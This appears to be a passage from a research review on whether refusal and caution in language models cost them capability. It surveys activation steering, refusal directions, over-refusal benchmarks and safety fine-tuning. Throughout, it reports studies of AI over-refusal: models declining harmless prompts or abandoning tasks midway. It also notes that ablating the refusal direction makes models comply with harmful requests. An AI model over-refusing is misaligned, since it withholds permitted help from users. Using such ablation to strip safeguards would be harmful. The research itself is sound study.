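The choice of features and the design of the autoencoder also affect how much capability a model loses when refusal is turned up. *CorrSteer* (2025) selects features whose activity during generation correlates with success on the task. It improved refusal of harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark by 27.1%, with a loss of 0.21% on MMLU. The model had no safety training, so its refusals probably started low, and the gain may come from the early part of the curve, where refusal rises with little loss of capability. Even so, the result is evidence that refusal can rise without disturbing what the model knows. *AbsTopK* (2025) compared autoencoders on Qwen and Gemma models. Conventional ones improved safety but lowered MMLU scores,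 while a design whose features can take negative as well as positive values kept more of the MMLU score. Steering towards something other than refusal can also preserve capability. *YaPO* (2026) steered models towards particular cultures and found MMLU scores close to the unsteered ones with every method it tried.

Another result from Phi-3 Mini does favour some overlap. Instead of clamping feature 22373, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied its existing value. Multiplying leaves a zero at zero, so this can affect an exam question only if the feature already has some small value there. Multiplying by 100 left the MMLU score almost unchanged at 67.7%, but multiplying by 500 cut it to 1.8%. The refusal feature must therefore be at least slightly active on harmless questions. However, a score so far below guessing means that the model had mostly stopped giving a valid letter, rather than choosing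 the wrong one. A feature can also be slightly active without contributing to the answer. Switching it off and checking whether accuracy falls would test whether the model needs it.

### Overlap with learning is not overlap with knowledge

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for overlap in the weights rather than steering a finished model. For five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the finished chat model. They ranked the directions in this difference by how much of the change each accounts for, and treated the top ones as a candidate "safety subspace", a set of directions that might hold the model's safety training.

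They then fine-tuned the chat model further, either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 examples of harmful answers. Each round of fine-tuning produces an update Δ, the change in the weights. The researchers kept only the part of it that lies in the candidate subspace and added that part to the chat model's weights W:

W′ = W + PΔ

The matrix P makes the selection. The subspace contained the same share of the harmful update as of the mathematical one, and no more than a random subspace of equal size. If it were specific to safety, it should have contained more of the harmful update. Yet the part of each update it contained had an unusually large effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, keeping a quarter of the directions raised GSM8K accuracy from 13% to 21%, while random choices raised it to 16% or 17%. For the harmful update, the same selection raised a harmfulness score from 2.80 to 3.29 out of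 5, while random choices raised it to between 3.05 and 3.11. The model seems to change easily along these directions, whatever it is learning.

When Ponkshe and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the mathematics training data and removed the candidate directions from the resulting update, the model became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. If the chat model's training and the harmful fine-tuning acted on a shared safety mechanism in opposite ways, those two updates should overlap most, but they did not at any layer of any of the five models. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the researchers selected directions from one layer at a time, across ten layers, and found no layer where this separated safety from task learning.

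MMLU accuracy nevertheless stayed at about 61–62% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 64–65% in the 3B version, however much of the update the researchers kept or removed. This is because P in the equation acts only on Δ, the latest change. W, which holds what the model already knew about subjects such as history and biology, stays the same at every setting.

Suppose a model's weights have only two directions, with 5 units along each, and its knowledge of history depends entirely on the second. Safety training and mathematics training each change the weights by about half a unit along the first direction. The two updates overlap completely, but neither affects history. Now suppose history also depends on the first direction. Removing a half-unit update still leaves the original 5 units in place, and the history score barely changes. The stable MMLU scores are compatible with both cases, so they are weak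 evidence that safety and stored knowledge are separate. A stronger test would remove the candidate directions from W itself and check whether MMLU falls.

Harmful training shared directions with mathematics training just as safety training did, so the overlap is not specific to caution. This suggests that the different kinds of training interfere with each other because they affect the same easily changed weights. The result is relevant to how safety fine-tuning affects reasoning, but it gives no reason to expect cautious traits to reduce capability more than other traits do.

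### Several refusal directions, and the difference between harm and refusal

Most work on steering refusal uses no autoencoder. It relies on a refusal direction r, a trait direction that contrasts requests the model ought to refuse with harmless ones, using the activations just before its answer. Adding r makes a model decline harmless requests. To remove it, they subtract the part of each activation x that lies along r:

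x′ = x − (x·r) r

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations was often enough to control refusal. Removing that direction tends to make the model comply with harmful requests.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed the direction separately for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These included refusing to write hate speech, assist with crimes, answer incomplete requests, and go along with requests that treat the model as a person. The directions for hate speech and crime almost coincide, with a cosine similarity of 0.917, while the direction for incomplete requests is nearly at right angles to a standard safety direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.127.

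Steering along any of the eleven directions still had much the same effect. Strong steering made Gemma refuse at least 98% of harmful prompts and at least 88% of harmless ones. The directions differed mostly in how the refusals were worded. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one from personifying requests made the model stress that it isn't human.

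One possible reason is that different kinds of refusal share many autoencoder features. For each of eleven kinds, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, whose activity best separated prompts that call for refusal from harmless ones. Depending on the layer, between 421 and 591 features appeared on all eleven lists. Because 1,000 is a generous cutoff, the real shared core may be smaller. Other features are more specialised, such as those that go with legal disclaimers.

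If the shared core is what overlaps with knowledge and reasoning, all eleven directions should lower accuracy about equally at the same η. If the specialised features are what overlap, the direction for pointing out missing information might lower accuracy much less than the one for refusing to help with a crime. Either could be true, because Joad and colleagues measured whether the models refused the right prompts, not how well they reasoned. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, find that refusal seems less separable from general ability in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, than in earlier chat models.

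Refusing a harmful request also involves both recognising the harm and deciding to decline, which a single direction can conflate. Joad and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that separate them. Zhang and Sun split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal, and Yeo and colleagues found separate sets of autoencoder features for harm and for refusal. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same division and couples the two directions to make safety training more robust. In Joad and colleagues' data, the most widely shared features respond to harmful or prohibited content, so some of the shared core of refusal may be harm recognition.

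The two directions correspond to different dispositions. Pushing a model towards seeing harm makes it read danger into innocent messages, which is close to suspicion, while pushing it towards declining may make it refuse requests that it still represents as harmless. Feature 22373 looks more like a push towards declining. At 12 it raised refusal of safe WildGuard prompts by 62 points and of unsafe ones by 38, though the unsafe rate had only 42 points left to rise. If so, the losses on Phi-3 Mini are some evidence of how declining affects capability, but very little evidence of how suspicion does. Pushing the model along each direction by the same η and testing it on MMLU and GSM8K would show whether the two reduce capability by different amounts.

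### Steering only when the prompt calls for it

Conditional steering uses a judgement about harm to decide when to push towards refusal:

h′ = h + g α r

The gate g is 1 if the prompt looks harmful and 0 otherwise. O'Brien and colleagues took the idea from Lee and colleagues, who had found in 2024 that steering along a refusal direction can lower general performance. O'Brien's team used a separate 7-billion-parameter model as the gate to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They clamped feature 22373 at 12 in Phi-3 Mini for prompts it classified as unsafe and ran the model normally on the rest.

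This recovered nearly all of the lost performance. MMLU rose back to 66.2% and GSM8K to 84.7%, slightly above its unsteered level. The model refused 85.9% of unsafe WildGuard prompts, compared with 96.0% under constant steering, because the classifier missed some of them.

Other studies also find that constant steering reduces capability more than conditional steering does. *PatchBench* (2026) uses always-on refusal steering as a control for a conditional method built from the same harmless prompts. The always-on version refuses harmful requests at a high rate but does noticeably worse on harmless ones, even though the researchers chose its strength to limit the damage. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses no outside classifier and steers only when the model's own activations show a refusal-related state. The steered model performs close to the unsteered one on harmless benchmarks. For this to work, the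 model's activations must distinguish most harmless prompts from the ones it would refuse.

The recovered scores mainly measure how well the gate sorts prompts, so they are weaker evidence about why steering reduced accuracy than they might seem. For an arithmetic problem, g is 0 and the equation leaves the activation unchanged. Accuracy therefore has to recover, whether the harm came from refusal overlapping heavily with reasoning or would have come from steering strongly in any direction. A gate would restore accuracy just as well if the model were steered with the philosophy feature.

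The conditional steering results show that a model can refuse firmly without losing capability on other tasks, as long as it refuses only in response to particular prompts. A disposition would be present when the model solves an arithmetic problem as well as when it is asked for a bomb recipe. Conditional steering avoids the loss by not creating a disposition.

To find the cause, experimenters would need questions that trigger refusal but still have a correct answer, such as MMLU questions on virology or computer security. They could then steer the model with the refusal direction and with many other directions of equal length, and compare its accuracy on those questions, scoring by letter probabilities so that refusals don't count as errors. If the refusal direction lowered accuracy more than nearly all the others, entanglement would be the better explanation. If its effect were about average,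 the loss would come from steering in general.

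## Over-refusal and answers withheld

When a test counts refusals as errors, a cautious model can score lower without knowing any less. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Its developers then make it more cautious, and it declines 10 of the 100. If it would have answered 8 of those correctly, its score falls from 80% to 72%. In general, refusing a share r of the questions lowers the score by r × a, where a is the accuracy the model would have had on them.

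On the 90 questions it still answers, the model gets 72 right, or 80%, the same as before. A model that had lost knowledge would do worse on those 90. But accuracy on attempted questions can mislead if the model mostly declines hard ones. If it had refused 10 questions and would have got only 2 of them right, its accuracy on the rest would have risen to 78/90, or 87%, with no gain in knowledge. Comparing the model before and after the push on the same 90 questions is safer.

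Anthropic's recent models provide a large real example, because the refusals come from outside the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is open to everyone, but separate classifiers block many of its exchanges about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is limited to vetted users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI scored the previous version, Fable 5, on the GPQA Diamond science questions. The score was 93.18% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of all the questions, and Fable 5, the stronger model, could presumably have answered most of those too.

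The loss is smaller on tests that rarely trigger the classifiers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, when other models took over blocked tasks, and 79.03% when those tasks counted as failures. The other models took over 23 of 267 tasks, and the gap between the scores corresponds to 16 tasks, so they solved about 70% of the blocked tasks. The blogger paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) reports a similar gap of 5.1 points between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's own results.

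Anthropic can change such scores without altering the model's weights. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. A cautious disposition is harder to interpret because it acts inside the model, where it could withhold some answers and make others worse at the same time.

### Measuring over-refusal

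XSTest, a benchmark that Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also includes unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Later sets such as OR-Bench and PHTest contain many more prompts that look harmful but aren't.

Leading models now refuse few of the harmless prompts used to test for over-refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic over-refusal sets "close to saturated". Anthropic's system card gives refusal rates for harmless requests on sensitive subjects across 16 policy areas and seven languages.

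| Model | Refused with no system prompt | Refused on claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that caused the losses on GPQA, so the rates reflect only the models' own refusals. On claude.ai, the company's consumer service, a system prompt with safety instructions makes the models slightly more cautious. For Fable 5.1, it raised the share of harmful requests handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53% and increased over-refusal by about a third of a percentage point. If refusals of exam questions rose by the same amount, the model's score could fall by at most that much.

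Over-refusal is much more common in some other settings. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio as input, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of its harmless queries. Adding a written description of the background to the audio lowered every model's average refusal rate. Instructing the models to scrutinise requests had no consistent effect on refusals, and reduced them for some models and categories.

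Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* counts a reply as a refusal only if two judge models from different families agree, and it logs classifier blocks separately. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale, from a direct answer to a reply that rejects even safe, related requests. The second point covers hedged replies that may leave out key details. A yes-or-no count might treat such a reply as an answer, while a scorer looking for the missing detail would mark it wrong, and the model would seem to have lost knowledge it had only withheld.

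Models can also refuse partway through a task. The biology software company LatchBio found that on several of its benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had already produced about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. A test that checks only the final result scores these refusals as zero, the same as if the model had been unable to start.

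### Steering a model to answer

If caution only hides answers, reducing it should bring them back. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four small open models away from over-refusal using five methods. The simplest used the difference in average activations described in section 1. They contrasted answers to harmless prompts with refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, using 256 training examples. The examples to imitate also included refusals of harmful requests, so that steering wouldn't remove those refusals too. They chose the steering strength that made the models answer as many harmless prompts as possible while answering few harmful ones.

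The table shows the results for this method. PHTest figures are the share of prompts answered, and the last two columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | PHTest before | PHTest after | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 92% | −7 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 94% | −3 | −1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 100% | +1 | +1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% | 81% | 0 | 0 |

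None of these changes in accuracy was statistically significant. Across all five methods and four models, only one combination significantly reduced general ability. Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy fell from 62% to 33% with a steering vector trained directly to make example answers more likely. Yet the share of PHTest prompts it answered rose by only 4 percentage points, the smallest increase of any method on that model. The loss therefore seems to come from that vector rather than from the change in refusal.

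The evidence that ability survived steering is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. Before steering, Gemma scored 0% on GSM8K because it didn't follow the required answer format, and the other three models scored between 19% and 45%. Each test also used only 500 questions, so a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

The recovered answers were probably already available to the model. The simplest steering method adds the same vector whatever the question is about. A single vector built from 256 examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of new questions, so the content must come from the model. This argument has a gap because the PHTest score measures how often a model answers, not how often it is right. A test could close the gap by steering a model on exam questions it normally refuses. If the model were as accurate on these as on equally hard questions it normally answers, that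 would show it had been withholding the answers.

If refusal were tightly entangled with general ability, a strong push away from it should lower MMLU scores too, because the curvature term from section 1 is the same in both directions. Goyal and Daumé found little damage, but their pushes may have been much weaker than the ones that halved Phi-3 Mini's scores.

The steering did have a safety cost, since it made the models easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests.

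### How training makes harmless prompts look harmful

Over-refusal can arise even when every training example has the right label. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) examines activations and the training process to find out why.

In plots of Llama 2 7B's activations at the last token of each prompt, harmful prompts and harmless ones that the model tends to refuse formed visibly different groups at layer 13 of 32. The groups increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. This suggests that the model picks up the difference in its middle layers and then loses it or stops using it. The plots show only two of 4,096 dimensions, though, so the groups may still be separate in directions that the plots leave out.

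The second part concerns gradients, which determine how each training example changes the weights. Let the refusal margin m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of the correct answer. For a harmless prompt, let g be the gradient of the loss when the target is the correct answer, and g′ the gradient when the target is a refusal. One training step on harmful prompts, with average gradient ḡ and a small step size ε, changes the margin by about

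Δm ≈ ε (g′ − g)·ḡ

If ḡ is more similar to g′ than to g, learning to refuse harmful prompts also makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless one. Suppose g′·ḡ = 0.6, g·ḡ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. Each step then adds 0.04 to the margin. If nothing else changes, 50 steps add 2, which multiplies the odds of refusing by e², or about 7.4.

Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in Llama 2 7B. Refusals are repetitive, so the gradients from different harmful prompts point in similar directions and add up. Gradients from ordinary harmless prompts vary more and partly cancel out.

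Their training method, GOAL, takes the ten main directions of the harmful gradients as a "refusal subspace". When it trains on a harmless prompt that looks harmful, it removes the part of the gradient in that subspace:

g̃ = g − Pg

P picks out the part of g that lies in the subspace. The method leaves the gradients from harmful prompts unchanged, because weakening them could also weaken the refusals that developers want. It also pushes apart the final-layer activations of harmful and harmless-looking prompts. Chen and colleagues trained adapters on 500 examples, including 100 harmless-looking ones with helpful answers. The first three columns of the table show the share of harmless prompts that Llama 2 7B answered, and the last column shows its accuracy.

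| Training | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | OKTest | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.0% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 46.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.8% | 66.0% | 92.3% | 47.0% |
| With the gradient step only | 92.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 47.2% |
| Full GOAL | 95.1% | 77.0% | 97.0% | 46.8% |

On OR-Bench-Hard, the gradient step alone improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 6 points, and the full method improved on it by 11. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of examples produced nearly four-fifths of the total improvement, and on PHTest it did slightly better than the gradient step alone. The subspace is therefore a useful refinement, and much of the over-refusal disappears once the training data include enough harmless-looking prompts with good answers.

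Across three models and four general tests, full GOAL never lowered accuracy by more than 0.71 points. Llama 2 7B went from answering about a quarter of OR-Bench-Hard to answering over three-quarters, while its MMLU score stayed the same. Refusal can therefore change this much without affecting what MMLU measures. If over-refusal had been holding the MMLU score down, the score should have risen. Few MMLU questions look dangerous enough to refuse, so over-refusal of this kind can explain a drop on virology questions much better than a drop on world history questions.

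All three models are old, and current ones refuse far fewer harmless prompts. The result still shows that training a model to refuse some requests can make it refuse others without removing the knowledge needed to answer them.

### Questions that have no answer

A model can also be cautious about its own knowledge. Even when it doesn't treat a request as dangerous, it might reply that it doesn't know, that the evidence is missing or that the question makes no sense.

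Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that break a formal rule, such as one asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Models often answer such questions anyway, in this case with 0. Du and Hu asked whether the models miss the problem or notice it and answer regardless.

Researchers paired impossible mathematics and coding questions with similar answerable ones and recorded the model's activations before it wrote anything. Using only the answerable questions, they found the 100 directions along which activations vary most, which largely reflect topic and format. They removed those directions, then took the average remaining difference in activations between impossible and answerable questions. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, this single direction separated the two kinds of question with an average AUC of 0.939. This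 means a randomly chosen impossible question scored higher than a randomly chosen answerable one about 94% of the time.

The direction is almost perpendicular to the one for refusing harmful requests, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087. This figure is low partly because it excludes the 100 shared directions. In the full activation space, the average was 0.24, and about four-fifths of that overlap came from the shared directions. Du and Hu also compared six models before and after instruction training and found that the two directions were already nearly perpendicular beforehand.

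Du and Hu confirmed by steering that the direction affects behaviour. When they added it in Mistral 7B, the model began treating valid problems as invalid in 33% to 35% more of the eligible cases than with a random direction. Subtracting it made the model answer 38% to 44% more of the impossible questions it had previously flagged. The effect was less regular in other models, and neither adding nor subtracting the direction worked for mathematics in Qwen3-14B. A language model did most of the labelling, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

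This direction rarely produced explicit refusals, unlike the eleven refusal directions that Joad and colleagues tested. The models pointed out the invalid step without saying that they couldn't help. Too much of this caution can still lower accuracy, because a model that calls a valid problem impossible withholds an answer it might have given.

Strong steering also made some outputs degenerate. At one fairly high strength, 9.5% of Mistral 7B's outputs were degenerate, compared with 31.5% to 45.5% for the other three models. Steering with random directions of the same length reproduced this difference, so some models apparently tolerate strong steering better than others, whether or not the direction is related to caution.

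Because the cosine similarity between the directions is low, a capability loss from refusal may not carry over to caution about knowledge. The low similarity doesn't show that caution about knowledge reduces capability less, since it gives little evidence of how steering affects accuracy. Du and Hu also limit their main claim to questions that break formal rules. Steering had a weaker effect when a passage lacked the requested fact, and the models declined too rarely without steering for the researchers to reliably test the reverse.

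### When declining is the better answer

A language model gets fewer questions right if it refuses ones it would probably have answered correctly. It can avoid errors by refusing questions it would probably get wrong, but most benchmarks give no credit for that.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on 70 easy questions and 20% accurate on 30 hard ones. If it answers all 100, it gets 63 + 6 = 69 right and 31 wrong. If it declines the hard ones, it gets 63 right and 7 wrong. Its accuracy over all 100 questions falls by 6 points, but the share of its answers that are wrong falls from 31% to 10%.

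| Scoring rule | Answers all 100 | Declines the 30 hard ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One point per right answer | 69 | 63 |
| Minus a quarter point per wrong answer | 61.25 | 61.25 |
| Minus one point per wrong answer | 38 | 56 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 69% | 90% |

More generally, suppose a wrong answer costs λ points and declining costs nothing. Answering with probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so the model should answer only when

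p > λ / (1 + λ)

If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one (λ = 1) and an abstention scores zero, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers lose nothing (λ = 0), which is how MMLU and GSM8K are normally scored, it should always guess. On those tests, a model that has learned to admit ignorance appears to have lost ability. Measuring accuracy only on attempted questions rewards abstaining too much, since a model could reach 100% by answering only one very easy question.

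The scoring rule can change how two models compare. On factual questions without access to sources, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. It scores higher when only right answers count and slightly lower when errors count against it, although the latter difference is within the margin of error.

Experiments on cautious dispositions should report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and should also make the model give its best guess on each question it declined. If steering a model towards caution makes it decline 30 questions and its guesses are right on 24 of them, it was withholding answers it had. If only 6 are right, the researchers should check how the unsteered model did on the same 30. If it also got 6 right, the caution was well placed, but if it got 24 right, the steering damaged the model's ability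 to answer.

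## Safety training and lost reasoning

Some of the largest capability losses that researchers have linked to caution come from fine-tuning reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model on 1,000 short refusals, and its average score on mathematics and science fell by about half. Either the caution or the way the refusals were written could have caused the drop.

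The idea of an "alignment tax", that a model trained to be safe may be weaker than the raw model, is older than reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. In early 2025, Jiang and colleagues released SafeChain, a set of refusals that include reasoning, and reported that training on it made reasoning models safer and raised some of their benchmark scores. Huang and colleagues checked this and found that reasoning got worse.

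### What a refusal example teaches

Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal. Their own dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful request with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a short refusal. The SafeChain examples include long reasoning before the refusal. In the example where a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations, the reasoning covers why someone might ask, what the law says and what harm could follow.

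Fine-tuning on either dataset minimises the same loss:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request and yₜ is token number t of the example response. The sum counts every token equally, whether it expresses the decision to refuse or only a habit of style. But the gradient raises each token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so it raises the score of a token at 0.01 about 20 times as strongly as one at 0.95. Text in an unfamiliar style therefore changes a model more than text it might have written itself.

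A reasoning model normally writes hundreds of words before it answers, but in a DirectRefusal example the thinking stops after six. Five passes over 1,000 examples train the model on this pattern 5,000 times. Every request in the set is harmful, so no example shows the model that it should still think at length about mathematics. The examples fit a rule of stopping early on every request as well as they fit a rule of stopping early only on harmful ones.

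The problem with long refusals is that most of their tokens have little to do with refusing. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared Qwen3-0.6B's predictions with and without a safety instruction in its context. On responses to 500 harmful prompts, the predictions differed most in the first 10 tokens and much less after the 30th. The biggest differences were at openers such as "Sure" and "Here". Because differences like these are concentrated in a few tokens, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, trained on only about 2% of tokens. Their models became safer and kept more of their reasoning than models trained on every token.

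### The tax under two kinds of refusal

Huang and colleagues modelled the production of a reasoning model in two stages, with reasoning training of a chat model followed by safety training. For the first stage, they downloaded three 32-billion-parameter models that had already been trained to reason (s1.1, LIMO and a distilled DeepSeek-R1), all built on the same Qwen chat model. For the second, they fine-tuned all the weights on 1,000 examples from one of the two datasets. They then measured how often each model gave a harmful answer to 1,000 questions from the BeaverTails dataset. The table gives the results for s1.1 as percentages.

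| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

After training on direct refusals, s1.1 did worse on all three tests than the chat model had before it was trained to reason. Training on SafeChain lowered s1.1's score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Taken alone, these results fit the entanglement hypothesis, since the more cautious model lost more reasoning ability.

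Added caution can't explain why LIMO scored lower on GPQA after training on SafeChain, because the model didn't become safer. Its score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, a loss of 16 of 198 questions, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. After the same training, the distilled DeepSeek model answered only two fewer questions correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the training did less damage because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, so their style was familiar. However, the distilled model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

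Some of the lost accuracy may come from refusals to answer. Xie and colleagues found that a smaller version of s1.1 answered only about half of the harmless prompts in XSTest after training on DirectRefusal. A model that readily generates "I should not answer this question!" might also do so on exam questions. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers were refusals. But accuracy fell by 43 points on MATH500, which contains little that looks dangerous, so refusals triggered by alarming content can't be the main cause.

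### Rewriting the refusals

If unfamiliar text causes the damage, putting the same refusals into the model's own words should reduce it. Xie and colleagues tested this with a method they call distribution-grounded refinement. They had the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 rewrite each example's reasoning in its own words, and then the final response. They kept the original when a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions instead of following them. They then ran the training as before.

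The experiments used DirectRefusal and two other datasets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, of about 1,000 examples each. STAR-1 contains reasoning that refers to a safety policy, and R1-ACT contains reasoning that follows fixed steps to assess each request for harm. In the table, "reasoning" is the average over four benchmarks, and "safe responses" is the average over three sets of harmful prompts.

| Training data | Reasoning | Safe responses | Harmful answers on BeaverTails |
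| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% | 55.1% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% | 1.9% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7% | 98.4% | 17.1% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% | 4.8% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1% | 98.4% | 40.0% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% | 39.9% |

Rewriting removed 77% of the accuracy loss for DirectRefusal, 58% for R1-ACT and 20% for STAR-1. The R1-ACT comparison is the clearest because the model was equally safe with both versions. Its loss shrank from 36.7 points to 15.5. With DirectRefusal, the model also became slightly less safe, so a little of the recovered accuracy may reflect weaker caution. The same caveat applies to the 32-billion-parameter s1.1. Rewriting recovered 61% of its loss, but its rate of safe responses to WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, fell from 91.6%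 to 82.0%.

Rewriting probably also made DirectRefusal's one-line thoughts longer. These results therefore don't separate the effect of familiar wording from the effect of longer reasoning, but in either case the cause would be the training data.

Xie and colleagues also varied the number of training examples, and the results are the paper's strongest evidence against entanglement. After ten DirectRefusal examples, the 7-billion-parameter model responded safely to 89.3% of harmful prompts and answered 51.8% of harmless XSTest prompts. After 1,000, the figures were 99.5% and 49.8%, so the extra examples made the model only slightly more cautious. But its reasoning accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 16.4% as the training samples grew. Most of that drop must come from something other than a growing disposition to refuse.

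### Training on the model's own answers

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, offer a way to separate the change that caution requires from the change that unfamiliar wording adds. Let p be the model's original distribution over answers to a request, and let a be the share of those answers that a safety filter accepts. Let p⁺ be the distribution over the accepted answers alone. If a training target r contains only accepted answers, then

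KL(r‖p) = −log a + KL(r‖p⁺)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term on the right is the same for every safe dataset. The second is zero if the examples are the model's own safe answers, and grows as the examples become less like those answers.

Suppose a model already declines a certain request 20% of the time. The first term is then −log 0.2, or about 1.6. If a refusal from another model runs to 300 tokens, and each token adds an average of 0.1 to the divergence, the second term is 30, nearly 20 times the first. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the refusal itself may account for little of the change. Lee and colleagues also note that divergence alone doesn't determine how well a model reasons afterwards.

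Lee and colleagues collect a model's own safe answers by telling it that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then saving the responses that pass the filter. They remove the instruction before training.

Fu and colleagues go further, training the model on its own new responses rather than saved answers. The model responds to a prompt. A frozen copy of the model, with a safety instruction in its context, then computes its own probabilities for each next token of that response. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so almost nothing changes where the two already agree. For harmless prompts, the copy gets an instruction to be helpful instead.

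They compared three approaches on prompts from SafeChain, using five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows each approach's results averaged over the five models.

| Training | Harmful answers | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.1% | 68.3% |
| Answers from a larger model | 41.3% | 63.8% |
| The model's own saved answers | 17.2% | 64.8% |
| Token-by-token correction | 12.5% | 67.9% |

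The safest models lost the least reasoning ability, 0.4 points on average, while the models that learned from a larger model's answers lost 4.5 points and remained far less safe. This suggests that refusing harmful requests was not what damaged reasoning.

Token-by-token correction raised some coding scores, which offset losses in mathematics in the overall average. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 fell in all five models, by an average of 2.4 and 3.7 points respectively. Most of this came from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which lost 7.1 and 11.6 points. Qwen3-8B lost 0.4 and 0.6.

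### Protecting the weights that reasoning uses

Developers can also keep the same training examples but restrict which weights training can change. Xie and colleagues describe RPSA, a method that freezes the weights most critical to reasoning. It selects them using Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

Training an adapter is a blunter restriction, since it freezes all the original weights. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal changed most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. They then used the same examples to train adapters of rank 1, which allow only one direction of change per weight matrix. These adapters made three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full fine-tuning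 did and kept their reasoning close to its original level.

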